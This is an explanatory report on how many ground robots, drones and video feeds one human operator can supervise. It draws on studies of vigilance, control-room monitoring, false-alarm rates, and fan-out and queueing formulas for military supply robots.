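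Participants had the best combined speed and accuracy when the larger drone gave them a second view from a fixed orientation, and did better than with no drone. When the drone orbited, they reported the highest workload of any condition, including driving without a drone. People with better spatial ability performed better and found the work less demanding.

The extra workload may come from having to keep matching the drone's rotating view to the robot's camera. A drone that circles once every two minutes rotates its view by 90 degrees every 30 seconds, so the operator has to keep working out which direction on the screen is the robot's left.

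In *Human-Robot Interaction in the Context of Simulated Route Reconnaissance Missions* (2008), another of Jessie Chen's experiments, participants searched for targets along a route with a semi-autonomous drone, a semi-autonomous ground robot, a ground robot they had to drive themselves, or all three. They found no more targets with all three than with the drone or the semi-autonomous ground robot alone, and they were less likely to finish in time. They found the fewest targets with only the robot they had to drive, probably because driving took up so much attention.

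The 2010 review by Chen and colleagues reports that participants with all three vehicles tended to rely on the drone and ignore the semi-autonomous ground robot, though the robot was just as effective. The extra vehicle therefore gave them another task but not much more information.

The experiments differed mainly in what the drone was for. Chen and Clark's participants used its video for a task they already had, getting one robot to a target. In the route reconnaissance, each vehicle added another feed and more work. A drone is therefore most likely to help when it follows the robot and someone else flies it, or when it can fly itself. Both experiments took place in simulators, where nobody was jamming the link or hunting the robot, so a crew at the front may gain more or less than the participants did.

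### Where the drone should hover

Having someone else fly the drone spares the robot's operator some work but adds to the crew. Xiao, Dufek and Murphy describe this problem in *Visual Servoing for Teleoperation Using a Tethered UAV*. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, crews used one ground robot to follow and watch another as it worked. The second robot gave them an outside view, but a single task then required two to four operators, who had to coordinate.

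Xiao and colleagues propose a tethered drone that keeps the right view by itself through visual servoing, which means it moves to keep a chosen object in the same place in its camera's picture. This could give the robot's operator a steady outside view without a full-time pilot. But the tether can catch on branches, the drone can't keep an object in view once a wall hides it, and someone would still have to decide what it should look at.

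The best position for the drone depends on what the operator needs to judge. A drone directly overhead helps them line up the robot's tracks with a narrow bridge because it shows the gap on both sides, but the height of a bank is easier to judge from the side.

A camera tilted at 45 degrees is a reasonable compromise, because a vertical metre takes up about as much of the picture as a metre of flat ground running away from the camera. But a tree ten metres tall hides the ten metres of ground behind it. If the robot is driving beside a row of trees, the drone should hover over the open side so that the trees don't hide the robot, although the enemy may see the drone more easily there.

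A drone hovering above and behind the robot also reduces the need for mental rotation, because the top of the overhead picture is then the robot's direction of travel. When the robot turns, the drone can swing around to stay behind it, but the picture then rotates and no longer lines up with the map. If the drone keeps its orientation instead, the operator has to rotate the picture mentally.

Research on maps has found a similar trade-off. People steer better when the map keeps their direction of travel at the top, but they keep track of the wider area better when it keeps north at the top. For the stop-and-start driving of a supply run, a drone could reasonably avoid rotating its view along each stretch of road and turn it only at junctions, when the operator expects it.

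### Putting the views into one display

Software can do part of the matching between the onboard and overhead views. The simplest method is a shared map that shows where the robot and drone are and which way each camera is pointing. The operator can then see which field the drone is filming without recognising it. The software can also rotate the overhead picture to match the robot's heading.

Augmented overlays draw information on the live video. The 2010 review describes a drone display that marked threats, landmarks and areas of interest this way. If the software puts the same label on a bridge in both the onboard and the overhead video, the operator doesn't have to find the bridge twice. An overlay could also show distances. In one usability test, most participants said they wanted a depth indicator on the robot's video, especially when driving the robot themselves.

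Three-dimensional displays place the vehicles in a model of the ground that the operator can view from any angle. They show the heights that a straight-down view does not, if the model includes them.

Researchers in Singapore and France built FleetScape for inspecting buildings with drones (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026). The operator wears a headset and sees a miniature three-dimensional city that shows where each drone is. They can zoom in on a drone, change its route or fly it by hand. The display shows live video only from the selected drone, so one person can be responsible for 15 drones while watching one feed.

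Six experienced pilots tested it in a simulator. In each seven-minute session, they supervised 5, 10 or 15 largely autonomous drones inspecting five buildings. They had to cover as many of 532 inspection points as possible and deal with problems such as lost GPS. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked what was happening and what would happen next. Afterwards, the pilots rated their workload. The averages were:

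| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

As the number of drones rose from five to ten, the pilots lost track of individual drones much more than of the mission. A pilot could therefore know which buildings were nearly finished and still not know that a drone had lost its position. With 15 drones, several pilots mostly left them to the software and stepped in only when something went wrong.

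The fall in points covered per drone is weaker evidence that 15 drones were too many. The 15 drones covered an average of 32.1 points each, or about 480 of the 532 points, so some may have had little left to inspect.

Xu and colleagues consider five to ten drones the practical range. They calculated a figure of 10.6 from simulator times, but treat it as an upper limit because real delays and faults would lower it. One pilot said that five would be comfortable in the real world and ten would be pushing it.

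The study had only six pilots, so the exact scores are uncertain. It also had no comparison group using ordinary screens, so it can't show that the miniature city improved awareness. The pilots' comments suggest that the miniature helped them see where the drones were in relation to the buildings. But the pilots also wanted a flat map and a written list of each drone's status, and FleetScape provides both. One pilot turned to the flat map when he couldn't tell from the miniature which way to rotate the view.

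In an early version, the view automatically turned, zoomed and followed whichever drone the pilot selected. This got pilots to the drone faster, but they said it made them lose track of the rest of the mission, so the researchers replaced it with a gentler zoom.

The simulated GPS failures are the most useful part of the study for anyone supervising ground robots. When a drone lost GPS, the software showed its miniature in slightly the wrong place. Pilots then used the model only for rough positioning and relied on the drone's camera for precise flying. A ground robot has less room for such errors. If the display puts it two metres left of its true position, it may appear to be on the road when it is about to drive into the ditch.

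The model also has to match the current terrain. FleetScape's buildings didn't move, but a road near the front can have a new crater since the last scan. A drone overhead could update the model if it films the crater in time. Otherwise the display will show an intact road, and the operator has to notice the crater in the robot's video.

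## How many video feeds one person can watch

An operator notices a crater only if they are looking at the right feed while the crater is in view. That is likely with one robot and one camera. With a dozen feeds, most of the footage plays while the operator is looking at something else. Attention also fades over a long watch. Alert software can point the operator to the right feed, but when real events are rare, nearly all of its alerts may be false.

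### The eyes sample one feed at a time

People see sharply only across about two degrees at the centre of their view, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length. On a monitor 70 centimetres away, this sharp patch is about 2.4 centimetres wide. The eyes cover the rest by jumping from spot to spot, about three times a second. Outside the sharp patch, people can notice movement or a flash, but they often can't tell a soldier from a bush.

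An operator with several feeds therefore has to sample them. Suppose they look at each feed for two seconds in turn, and an event on one of them lasts five seconds. If they can see it only by looking straight at that feed, then:

chance of seeing the event ≈ (event time + look time) ÷ (number of feeds × look time)

With up to three feeds, the operator always catches it. The chance of catching it falls to 88% with four feeds, 39% with nine, 29% with twelve and 22% with sixteen. With twelve feeds, each one also goes unwatched for 22 seconds at a time, long enough for a robot at walking pace to travel about 30 metres.

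Real operators choose where to look rather than scanning in a fixed order. *See no evil*, a review of research on security surveillance by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, suggests a model in which four things determine where they look: how much something stands out, how much effort it takes to look there, how likely they think an event is, and how much it would matter. An experienced operator can do better than a fixed scan by watching the feeds where trouble is likely. But operators rarely check a feed that has been quiet all night, so there is a good chance they will miss an attack there.

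Movement in a neglected feed usually draws the eye, unless something interrupts the picture at that moment. People tend to miss changes that happen during a blink, a flicker or another disruption, according to *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012), a survey of control-room research for Dutch companies and public bodies. They also underestimate this weakness in themselves, even when they know about it (Hillstrom, Hope and Nee, 2008, cited in the same survey). A ground robot's video is often disrupted. If the picture freezes for two seconds while the robot is under trees, a person may be standing by the road when it returns, and the operator will not have seen them move there.

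Operators can also miss things in the feed they are watching. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Pirate stealth or inattentional blindness?* (Nasholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) defines it as failing to detect something unexpected but clearly visible while attending to a scene. An operator judging the depth of a rut could miss a drone in the corner of the same picture.

Putting more feeds on one monitor also shrinks each picture. From a drone 50 metres up, with the 60-degree lens described earlier, a soldier lying on the ground is about 38 pixels long in a picture 1,280 pixels wide. On a 1,920-pixel monitor split into sixteen, each picture is 480 pixels wide and the soldier is about 14 pixels long. Under an Australian government guideline that Schreibers and colleagues cite, detecting a person takes 40 pixels and following the general movement of people takes 20. Fourteen pixels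 is well short of both, though the guideline is for security cameras and applies only roughly to drone video.

### Attention fades over a long watch

People get worse at detecting rare events as they keep watching for them, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it after the Royal Air Force became concerned that its radar operators were missing submarines. In his clock test, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial once a second. A dozen times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that.

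Dream's delivery near Kupiansk should also have taken two hours. But Mackworth's watchers had 48 signals to find in that time, while a robot's operator may have one or two, and people tend to be worse at detecting rarer signals.

*The dangers of occupational vigilance*, a review of twelve studies from fields including the military, healthcare and air traffic control, reports that performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes. Most of that evidence comes from laboratory simulations, and expertise made a significant difference. *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) found that novices and generalist operators got worse over time, but specialists maintained their performance for the first hour and then improved. Overall, the participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms.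 The specialists' results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Human Ceiling*, a white paper from the surveillance company Ambient AI, that "no amount of diligence repeals" the decline.

Security marketing often claims that after 22 minutes an operator misses up to 95% of the activity on screen. The source usually cited is a 2002 article in the trade magazine *Security Oz*, not a published experiment. The figure is also far worse than what Mackworth or Donald and colleagues measured, so it shouldn't influence control room staffing.

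Researchers still disagree about why the decrement happens. Grier et al. (2003) argue that watching is hard work and uses up the mental resources people need to process what they see. They point out that people find vigilance tasks demanding and stressful. The rival explanation, which Ian Robertson and colleagues helped develop in the 1990s, is that monotonous tasks demand too little, so people stop paying attention and respond automatically.

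Interrupting the task is one way to test these explanations. If boredom is the cause, a different task should help, while exhausted people should need a rest. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) compared a complete rest with other interruptions and found that rest helped most. This favours exhaustion, although a rest also relieves boredom. The two explanations may also overlap, since forcing yourself to pay attention to something dull is tiring.

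*Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* describes a less steady decline in attention. In a 90-minute task using industrial security footage, 42 operators and 31 novices drifted in and out of engagement, in patterns that varied from person to person. That looks more like repeated lapses than gradual exhaustion, though a tired person may lapse more often.

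If a soldier supervising one mostly autonomous robot misses things because watching is exhausting, a second robot will make them miss more, but if they are bored, it might keep them alert. Jo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams*, point out that either too much or too little work can cause poor performance, so performance alone can't show which way to adjust the load. Their software also uses questionnaires and physiological signals to decide when to move work from one operator to another. They tested it with 32 people monitoring camera feeds from several robots, and concluded that asking operators before changing their workload works better.

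### Long missions with little to do

For *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Mary Cummings and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had participants supervise several simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours. The vehicles operated mostly on their own, and the participants occasionally had to set a new search area or identify a target. The researchers filmed them to see when they were paying attention.

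The person with the best score paid the most attention. But some people who scored nearly as well were distracted about 30% of the time, checking their phones, reading or getting up for a snack. Distraction barely lowered their scores because most tasks could wait a few minutes. It would do far more harm on a run like Dream's, where the operator had to stop the robot as soon as an enemy drone appeared. An average score can therefore make a distracted operator look safer than they are.

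The study is still good evidence that people won't watch a quiet screen for hours just because it is their job. A soldier in a shelter has a stronger reason to pay attention than a volunteer in a simulator, but may also have slept badly and be on the fourth run of the night.

### Four, nine and sixteen screens

The best-known experiment on the number of screens is by A. H. Tickner and E. C. Poulton (1973), who had people watch for suspicious events in a prison. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013), in *Looking for trouble*, give the detection rates. The last two columns apply those rates to an imaginary shift with one event on each feed:

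| Feeds | Events detected | Events seen on imaginary shift | Events missed on imaginary shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 84% | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 64% | 10.2 | 5.8 |

By these figures, a person watching sixteen feeds detects more events than a person watching nine, but misses four times as many. The seven extra feeds add fewer than three detections. A second person watching only those seven feeds would detect about six of the seven events on them, if they did as well as the people with nine feeds. Sixteen feeds may be acceptable where a missed event means a stolen coat, but they are harder to justify where it could mean losing a robot and its cargo.

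Ambient AI quotes the fall from 84% to 64% as evidence that detection gets worse as feeds multiply. The numbers are right, but Ambient AI leaves out the result for four monitors, which shows no decline between four and nine. The numbers also come from one experiment more than fifty years old. Stainer and colleagues don't say how often the prison events occurred or how long they lasted, so we can't assume the same percentages would hold on a supply run. The watchers did slightly worse than the fixed scan above would predict with four feeds, but much better with nine and sixteen, perhaps because the events lasted longer than five seconds or movement drew their attention.

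Schreibers and colleagues cite a control-room recommendation by Wood and Clarke, based on traffic and rail work, that an operator should watch no more than nine pictures if they contain considerable movement, and no more than sixteen if they contain little. When the operator must detect targets reliably, the recommendation is one active monitor, with the others blank until an alarm or event turns them on. But operators have complained that blank screens beside the main one are distracting.

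Even nine feeds are probably too many if they come from ground robots. Someone walking through a car park stands out on a fixed security camera's feed because little else is moving. On a moving robot's feed, the whole picture moves, so a soldier is less likely to notice the same person.

Wallace and Diffley's 1998 study is sometimes cited alongside Tickner and Poulton's, but it measured operators' confidence rather than their detection of targets. Stainer and colleagues report that 82% of the operators Wallace and Diffley interviewed were confident only with sixteen screens or fewer, and half felt comfortable with up to four. In an earlier experiment by Wallace and colleagues, people detected fewer targets as the number of town-centre scenes increased.

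Later work makes it hard to set a single limit. Hodgetts and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which performance was already falling at four scenes. They also describe a 2017 experiment in which people did worse when there was more to see, whether in one scene or across several. People detected important targets better than unimportant ones, and the gap widened with more scenes. One feed of a crowded crossroads could therefore be harder to watch than four feeds of empty fields.

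Two smaller trials in the survey by Schreibers and colleagues come closer to an operator's job. In one, ten traffic operators looked for objects on the hard shoulder of a road. They found objects more reliably when they checked one picture at a time instead of four together, but took somewhat longer. In the other, people supervised twelve pictures on three monitors for short periods and found the work intense but acceptable. They were comfortable using an extra monitor to spot new incidents while they dealt with an earlier one, but it did not improve their performance.

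Control rooms often far exceed these numbers. In a survey of British control rooms, there were between 27 and 520 cameras per operator, with up to 175 feeds on display at once. Operators with more than about 100 cameras tend to stop looking for trouble and only react to reports, and their chance of detecting an incident falls substantially. One control room had 1,100 camera views and three operators, or two at night. Operators there who spotted an incident called the police and immediately moved on because they felt they couldn't leave the other views unattended.

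These limits are all less precise than they look, and "sixteen screens" is not an established human limit. Schreibers and colleagues point out that many reports leave out screen size, picture resolution or viewing distance. They also found no studies of control rooms with modern digital video. Their survey dates from 2012, so better evidence may have appeared since.

### What people look at when they have a choice

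Experienced operators often watch one feed rather than many. Stainer and colleagues tracked the eyes of two operators in a police control room in Dundee, Scotland, which received about 100 camera feeds on a wall of 47 monitors. Each operator also had a "spot monitor", which could show any single feed. The operators wore the eye tracker for 15 minutes in each of three shifts.

Both operators spent more than 90% of their time on the spot monitor. In two of the sessions, one of them never looked at the wall. They chose feeds according to what they knew about the city, so they watched nightclubs closely at night and seldom in the morning. These observations cover only two people and don't show how many incidents were missed. But they suggest that an operator with 100 feeds may be watching one feed at a time and deciding when to switch.

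Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the gaze of twelve volunteers with no relevant experience as they watched recordings of two robots side by side for eight minutes. Each robot had three feeds, from the ceiling, its head and its gripper, for six in all. The robots worked in a kitchen or living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person.

The volunteers concentrated on a few of the six feeds. To see what made them look from one robot to the other, Zhou and colleagues compared each activity's share of these gaze shifts with its share of the time. Delicate gripper work drew more shifts than its share of the time would predict, while driving and standing idle drew fewer. One volunteer described getting bored with a robot when it got stuck, and watching it again once it seemed to find a new object.

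Supply robots need the opposite pattern of attention, because the robot that has stopped moving is often the one that needs help, and at the front it is also an easy target. The volunteers may have looked in different places than soldiers would, since they weren't responsible for the robots and had to talk aloud. The study did not measure whether they detected problems, so it can't show how many feeds they could handle. Even so, its findings are a good reason for a display to mark a robot that has been still for too long.

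People watching the same kind of scene also tended to agree on which actions drew their attention. If this is true of trained operators, a second person watching the same feeds may overlook the same things as the first, and the two would probably notice more if they divided the feeds between them.

### Why most alerts are false

Software can examine every feed at once and doesn't get tired, so alerts look like the obvious remedy. The difficulty is that real events are rare. Suppose an operator has twelve feeds and the software raises one false alarm per feed per hour. In an eight-hour shift:

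12 feeds × 1 false alarm per hour × 8 hours = 96 false alarms

Suppose one real event happens during the shift, and the software detects 95% of real events. The share of alerts that are real is then:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 96) ≈ 1%

Here about 99 out of 100 alerts are false, although a buyer may take "95% detection" to mean that 95 out of 100 are real. A false alert arrives every five minutes on average. If each takes 30 seconds to check, the operator spends 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift checking false alerts.

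Even with perfect detection, the share of real alerts would still be about 1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If each feed produced one false alarm every ten hours, about 9% of alerts would be real. If each produced one every 100 hours, about half would be real.

Operators learn how often alerts are real and respond accordingly. In experiments by James Bliss and colleagues in 1995, most people responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. An operator who did the same with the twelve feeds would ignore nearly every alert, probably including the real one. A soldier who expects an attack may well check more often than that, but probably won't check the 90th false alarm of the night as carefully as the first.

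Some people instead trust alerts too much. *Hybrid Security Systems* reports an experiment in which trained and untrained people did surveillance tasks with and without help from artificial intelligence. With that help, both groups were faster and detected more, but only the untrained group made more mistakes. The untrained group may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking, while training may have helped the other group reject bad alerts.

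A second check can filter out some false alarms. For example, the software could raise an alert only when both a thermal camera and an ordinary one detect a person. If this check let through 90% of the real events and 10% of the false alarms, about 8% of the twelve-feed operator's alerts would be real, up from 1%, but overall detection would fall from 95% to about 86%. The gain depends on the two cameras making different mistakes, since a deer that looks like a person to both would still trigger an alert.

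There is little evidence that such filters would work well near the front. Hodgetts and colleagues note that tracking software does markedly worse when people wear similar colours and works poorly when something blocks the view. Soldiers deliberately wear similar colours, and trees often hide them. Even when software correctly detects a change, a person still has to judge whether it matters.

Ordinary behaviour can also look like an emergency. The AI Incident Database describes a trial in aged-care homes where software monitored cameras and microphones for falls and calls for help. It raised false alerts when staff crouched or bent down to care for residents. Software designed to detect ambushes might do the same when soldiers crouch to unload a robot.

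The operators at the trial's monitoring centre saw no footage. When they received an alert, they contacted care staff, whereas a robot crew usually has nobody nearby to send. But the system also saved the 90 seconds before each event. This would be worth copying because a robot's operator could see how the situation began and might dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds.

### Watching, checking and responding to alerts

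The evidence favours one active feed for continuous watching, where a missed second could lose the robot. Wood and Clarke recommend 20-minute blocks with five minutes of rest, and shorter periods for some tasks. At level crossings, operators were more likely to keep detecting well in inspections shorter than five minutes. On a two-hour supply run, the 20-minute rule would mean four breaks, and a qualified person would have to take over during each. That person adds to the crew, though they could relieve several operators in turn.

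Nine feeds is a reasonable upper limit for general surveillance from fixed cameras if missing about one event in six is acceptable. No experiment described here supports nine feeds from moving robots.

An operator can check feeds occasionally if the robots can safely go without attention for a while. The maximum number of feeds then depends on how soon the operator must discover a problem. If they must discover it within a minute and each check takes ten seconds, they can cover six feeds but have no time for anything else. If they need half their time for radio calls and the map, they can cover three. Ten seconds may be optimistic, because every time the operator changes feeds they have to work out again where the robot is and what is happening around it.

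An operator who responds only to alerts can cover many more feeds, because the limit is the time it takes to check the alerts. If each feed produces one false alarm per hour and each check takes 30 seconds, 120 feeds would take up the whole shift and 12 would take up a tenth of it. But the operator would still miss whatever the software failed to detect, and would see the rest only after the alert. This can work for a robot that stops safely by itself and waits, but not for one that needs a person to spot mines.

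## Calculating how many robots one operator can serve

An operator who responds only to alerts doesn't have to watch every feed, but they still have to help each robot that gets into trouble, usually one at a time. A short formula uses how often each robot needs help and how long the help takes to calculate an upper limit on the number of robots one operator can serve. The limit is usually too high because the formula assumes that no two robots need help at the same time.

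### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* with a simple robot that drives in the direction the user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. The user can ignore this robot until it reaches the next turn or obstacle.

Neglect time depends on what performance counts as acceptable. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that a user who wants better average performance has to set a higher threshold, which shortens neglect time. A supply robot might drive itself for five minutes, but if it tends to drift towards a mined verge after 30 seconds, its neglect time on that road is 30 seconds.

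Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to one robot before leaving it alone. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. Most of this work is mental, so a better joystick saves little time.

### From two times to a number of robots

While one robot runs alone, the operator can help others. The number of other robots they can help is the neglect time (NT) divided by the interaction time (IT). Adding the robot they started with gives the fan-out:

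fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose each robot can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. The operator helps robot A, then spends 20 seconds each on B, C and D. By then A has been alone for 60 seconds and needs help again, so the fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4.

If neglect time falls to 10 seconds, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 20 + 1 = 1.5, which in practice means one robot. Each robot would need 20 seconds of help in every 30, so two robots would need 40 seconds of help every 30 seconds.

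Operator utilisation, the share of time an operator spends on tasks, is 100% with four robots in this example. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse above 70%. Three robots would keep this operator busy 75% of the time and two would do so 50% of the time, so a 70% limit reduces the number of robots the operator can supervise from four to two. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo similarly found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

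The formula also assumes that the robots are identical. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to help all the others. Suppose a team has three robots that each need 20 seconds of help. Two can run alone for 120 seconds on a good road, but the third can run alone for only 30 seconds on rough ground. The average neglect time is 90 seconds, which would give a fan-out of 5.5. But this team of three fails the check, because helping the two robots on the road takes 40 seconds and the third can wait only 30.

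Failing the check rules out only a fixed rotation. The operator could still manage by going back to the difficult robot after helping each of the others, but would have to organise the whole job around that one robot.

### Counting the robots that are moving

Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first tried putting simulated robots in random places with random goals and timing how long each ran before it stopped making progress. These times were consistently too long, because users stepped in before that point when they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot to get around an obstacle.

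Olsen and Wood therefore used activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets a new command:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

Overlap is the share of interaction time during which the robot is also active. It is close to 1 for a car, which moves while the driver steers, and 0 for a robot that stands still while the operator works out what to do. Setting overlap to 1 in the activity-time formula gives the original formula. With 60 seconds of neglect time and 20 seconds of interaction time, the fan-out is four if overlap is 1 and three if it is 0.

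The two answers are compatible. The operator is responsible for four robots, but one is always standing still and getting help, so only three are making progress. A quoted fan-out may refer to either the total or the number making progress. Xu and colleagues also describe fan-out in terms of activity time, so the 10.6 drones they calculated for FleetScape may include only active drones.

To test the formula, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find targets in simulated mazes with 18 robots. They couldn't observe interaction time directly because much of it happens in the user's head, so they divided activity time by the average number of active robots. If the formula was right, the result should have been the same for every kind of robot with the same controls. It was nearly the same for three kinds of robot in the main test (3.1, 2.8 and 2.9). But on a smaller screen that users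 had to scroll, the simplest robots took noticeably more effort than the others. The formula is a reasonable approximation, at least in a simulator where robots never crashed.

### Rough ground, speed and the enemy

Rough ground shortens neglect time because the robot sooner reaches something it can't handle. In Olsen and Wood's mazes, the most capable robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles. Users kept an average of 9.1 of these robots active when obstacles covered 22% of the maze, but only 5.1 when obstacles covered 35%, a fall of 44%. For the simplest robots, which stopped at every obstacle, the average fell by only 21%, from 1.8 to 1.5. A fan-out measured on a clear test track may therefore be especially misleading for the most capable robots.

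Speed has a similar effect, because a faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, the average number active fell from 2.5 to 0.9. But the slower robots covered about as much ground in total, since the number of active robots multiplied by their speed was almost the same at each speed. A manufacturer could therefore raise its robot's fan-out by slowing the robot down, but the robots would deliver no more supplies and each would spend longer in the open.

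Enemy action should also shorten neglect time, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. Dream, for example, needed its operator because an enemy drone was nearby, not because it was stuck or broken. A road-following robot might not have recognised the drone, and would then have kept driving well past the end of its neglect time.

The effect can be large. Suppose the terrain causes a problem every 300 seconds on average and the enemy independently causes one just as often. The robot then needs help every 150 seconds on average. If each problem takes 45 seconds to solve, the fan-out falls from 7.7 to 4.3. If the enemy problems instead take 90 seconds because the operator has to ask the drone pilot what is happening, the average interaction rises to 67.5 seconds and the fan-out falls to 3.2.

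### Adding the time a robot waits

The basic formula assumes that the operator starts helping as soon as a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + waiting time) + 1

If neglect time is 60 seconds, interaction time is 20 seconds and waiting time is 10 seconds, one operator can serve 60 ÷ (20 + 10) + 1 = 3 robots, one fewer than with no waiting.

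They distinguish two reasons a robot may have to wait. The operator may be helping another robot, or may have lost situational awareness and not know that this one needs help. To measure both, they had 12 people supervise four simulated drones, with three people at each of four levels of automation. Most had military or piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service.

Dealing with a drone's problem took participants an average of 82 seconds. Drones waited much longer for participants to notice a problem than for them to finish dealing with another one, an average of 264 seconds compared with 35. Participants sometimes left a drone circling because they had forgotten its next task, or let it fly into a dangerous area. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these times don't carry over to a real mission, but their proportions are informative.

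Including the waiting time reduced the calculated capacity in the harder missions by 36% to 67%, depending on the automation. The smallest reduction was with the most automated version, in which the software acted unless the participant objected. The version that did worst warned participants about busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones' current problems. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the result is still a useful warning for anyone designing an operator's display.

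The corrected formula can understate how many robots one operator could serve, because it treats all waiting as time the operator has lost. When a robot waits because the operator is helping another one, those seconds already count as the other robot's interaction time, so the formula counts them twice. Treating waiting as lost time is fair for unnoticed problems, because Cummings and Mitchell counted those only while the participant was doing nothing else. Such problems made up 63% to 72% of the delay in their experiment, so the double counting probably matters little there.

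A bigger difficulty is that waiting time depends on the number of robots, which is what the formula is supposed to calculate. A wait measured with four robots does not predict the wait with eight.

### How long a robot waits in the queue

Factories have the same problem when one mechanic looks after several machines. Mathematicians call it the machine interference problem, and Sztrik (1985) traces the first solutions to Benson and Cox (1951). In this model, a machine runs for a while, breaks down, waits if the mechanic is busy, and runs again after the repair. With robots as the machines and an operator as the mechanic, the model gives the waiting time for any number of robots.

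Suppose each robot runs alone for an average of 300 seconds and then needs an average of 45 seconds of help. Both times are exponentially distributed, so the chance that a period ends in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. The operator helps robots in the order they need it.

Each robot goes through a cycle of running alone, waiting and getting help. During an average cycle, the operator helps every robot once. If N is the number of robots, A the average time alone, S the average time for help and B the share of time the operator is busy, then:

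B = N × S ÷ (A + mean wait + S)

Rearranging this gives the wait:

mean wait = N × S ÷ B − A − S

To find B, it is enough to know how often no robot needs help. In the long run, the number of robots needing help rises from zero to one as often as it falls from one to zero, and the same is true of every other step. This balance, which *Machine-repairmen problem*, a chapter on production systems, sets out in full, gives:

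B = 1 − 1 ÷ [1 + N × r + N × (N − 1) × r² + … + N! × rᴺ], where r = S ÷ A

With 45 seconds of help and 300 seconds alone, r is 0.15. For two robots, the sum in brackets is 1 + 0.3 + 0.045 = 1.345, so the operator is busy 25.65% of the time. The mean wait is 2 × 45 ÷ 0.2565 − 300 − 45, or about 6 seconds. The same calculation for larger teams gives:

| Robots | Operator busy | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait before help begins | Distance travelled at 1 m/s | Robots running alone, on average |
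|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 13% | 6 s | 6 m | 1.7 |
| 4 | 49% | 38% | 22 s | 22 m | 3.3 |
| 6 | 69% | 60% | 46 s | 46 m | 4.6 |
| 8 | 84% | 77% | 83 s | 83 m | 5.6 |

The distances apply to a robot that keeps moving at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, after it needs help. They don't include the distance it covers while the operator works out what to do. A robot that stops by itself doesn't travel any further, but it stands in the open while it waits.

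The basic fan-out formula gives 300 ÷ 45 + 1 = 7.7, which allows seven robots. In the queue model, with seven robots, each one waits an average of 63 seconds whenever it needs help. That wait may be fine in a warehouse, but near the front, a robot that drives on for 63 metres in that time could easily be lost.

Larger teams also bring diminishing returns. Going from four robots to eight adds only 2.3 running robots, because the others are waiting or getting help.

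With two robots, 87% of requests get help immediately, and the rest wait an average of 45 seconds. A robot that keeps moving therefore travels an average of six metres past the point where it needed help, but this average combines most requests, where it travels no extra distance, with a few where it travels about 45 metres.

A commander might limit how long robots wait instead of how busy the operator is. If the mean wait must stay below 20 seconds, one operator can serve three of these robots, which would wait 13 seconds on average. The operator would then be free 62% of the time. Assigning more robots to each operator to save staff would reduce that free time and lengthen the wait.

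### Where the queue calculation is too optimistic

Sztrik showed that the time robots spend alone can follow other distributions with the same average without changing the equilibrium results, as long as help times remain exponential. The distribution of help times, however, strongly affects the wait. With two robots, the mean wait would fall from 6 seconds to about 3 if every intervention took exactly 45 seconds. If nine interventions in ten took 20 seconds and the tenth took four and a half minutes, the average would still be 45 seconds, but the mean wait would rise to about 10 seconds. Robots probably produce this kind of mixture, because most problems need a small correction and a few require winching a vehicle out of a ditch.

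The model also assumes that the operator learns at once when a robot needs help. A robot that stops at an obstacle can send an alert, but one that has taken the wrong road without detecting the error can't. If problems go unnoticed for an average of 30 seconds, the total delay with four robots rises from 22 seconds to about 50. Better detection by the robot could therefore save more time than a faster operator, because the 30 seconds would remain even if the operator solved every problem instantly.

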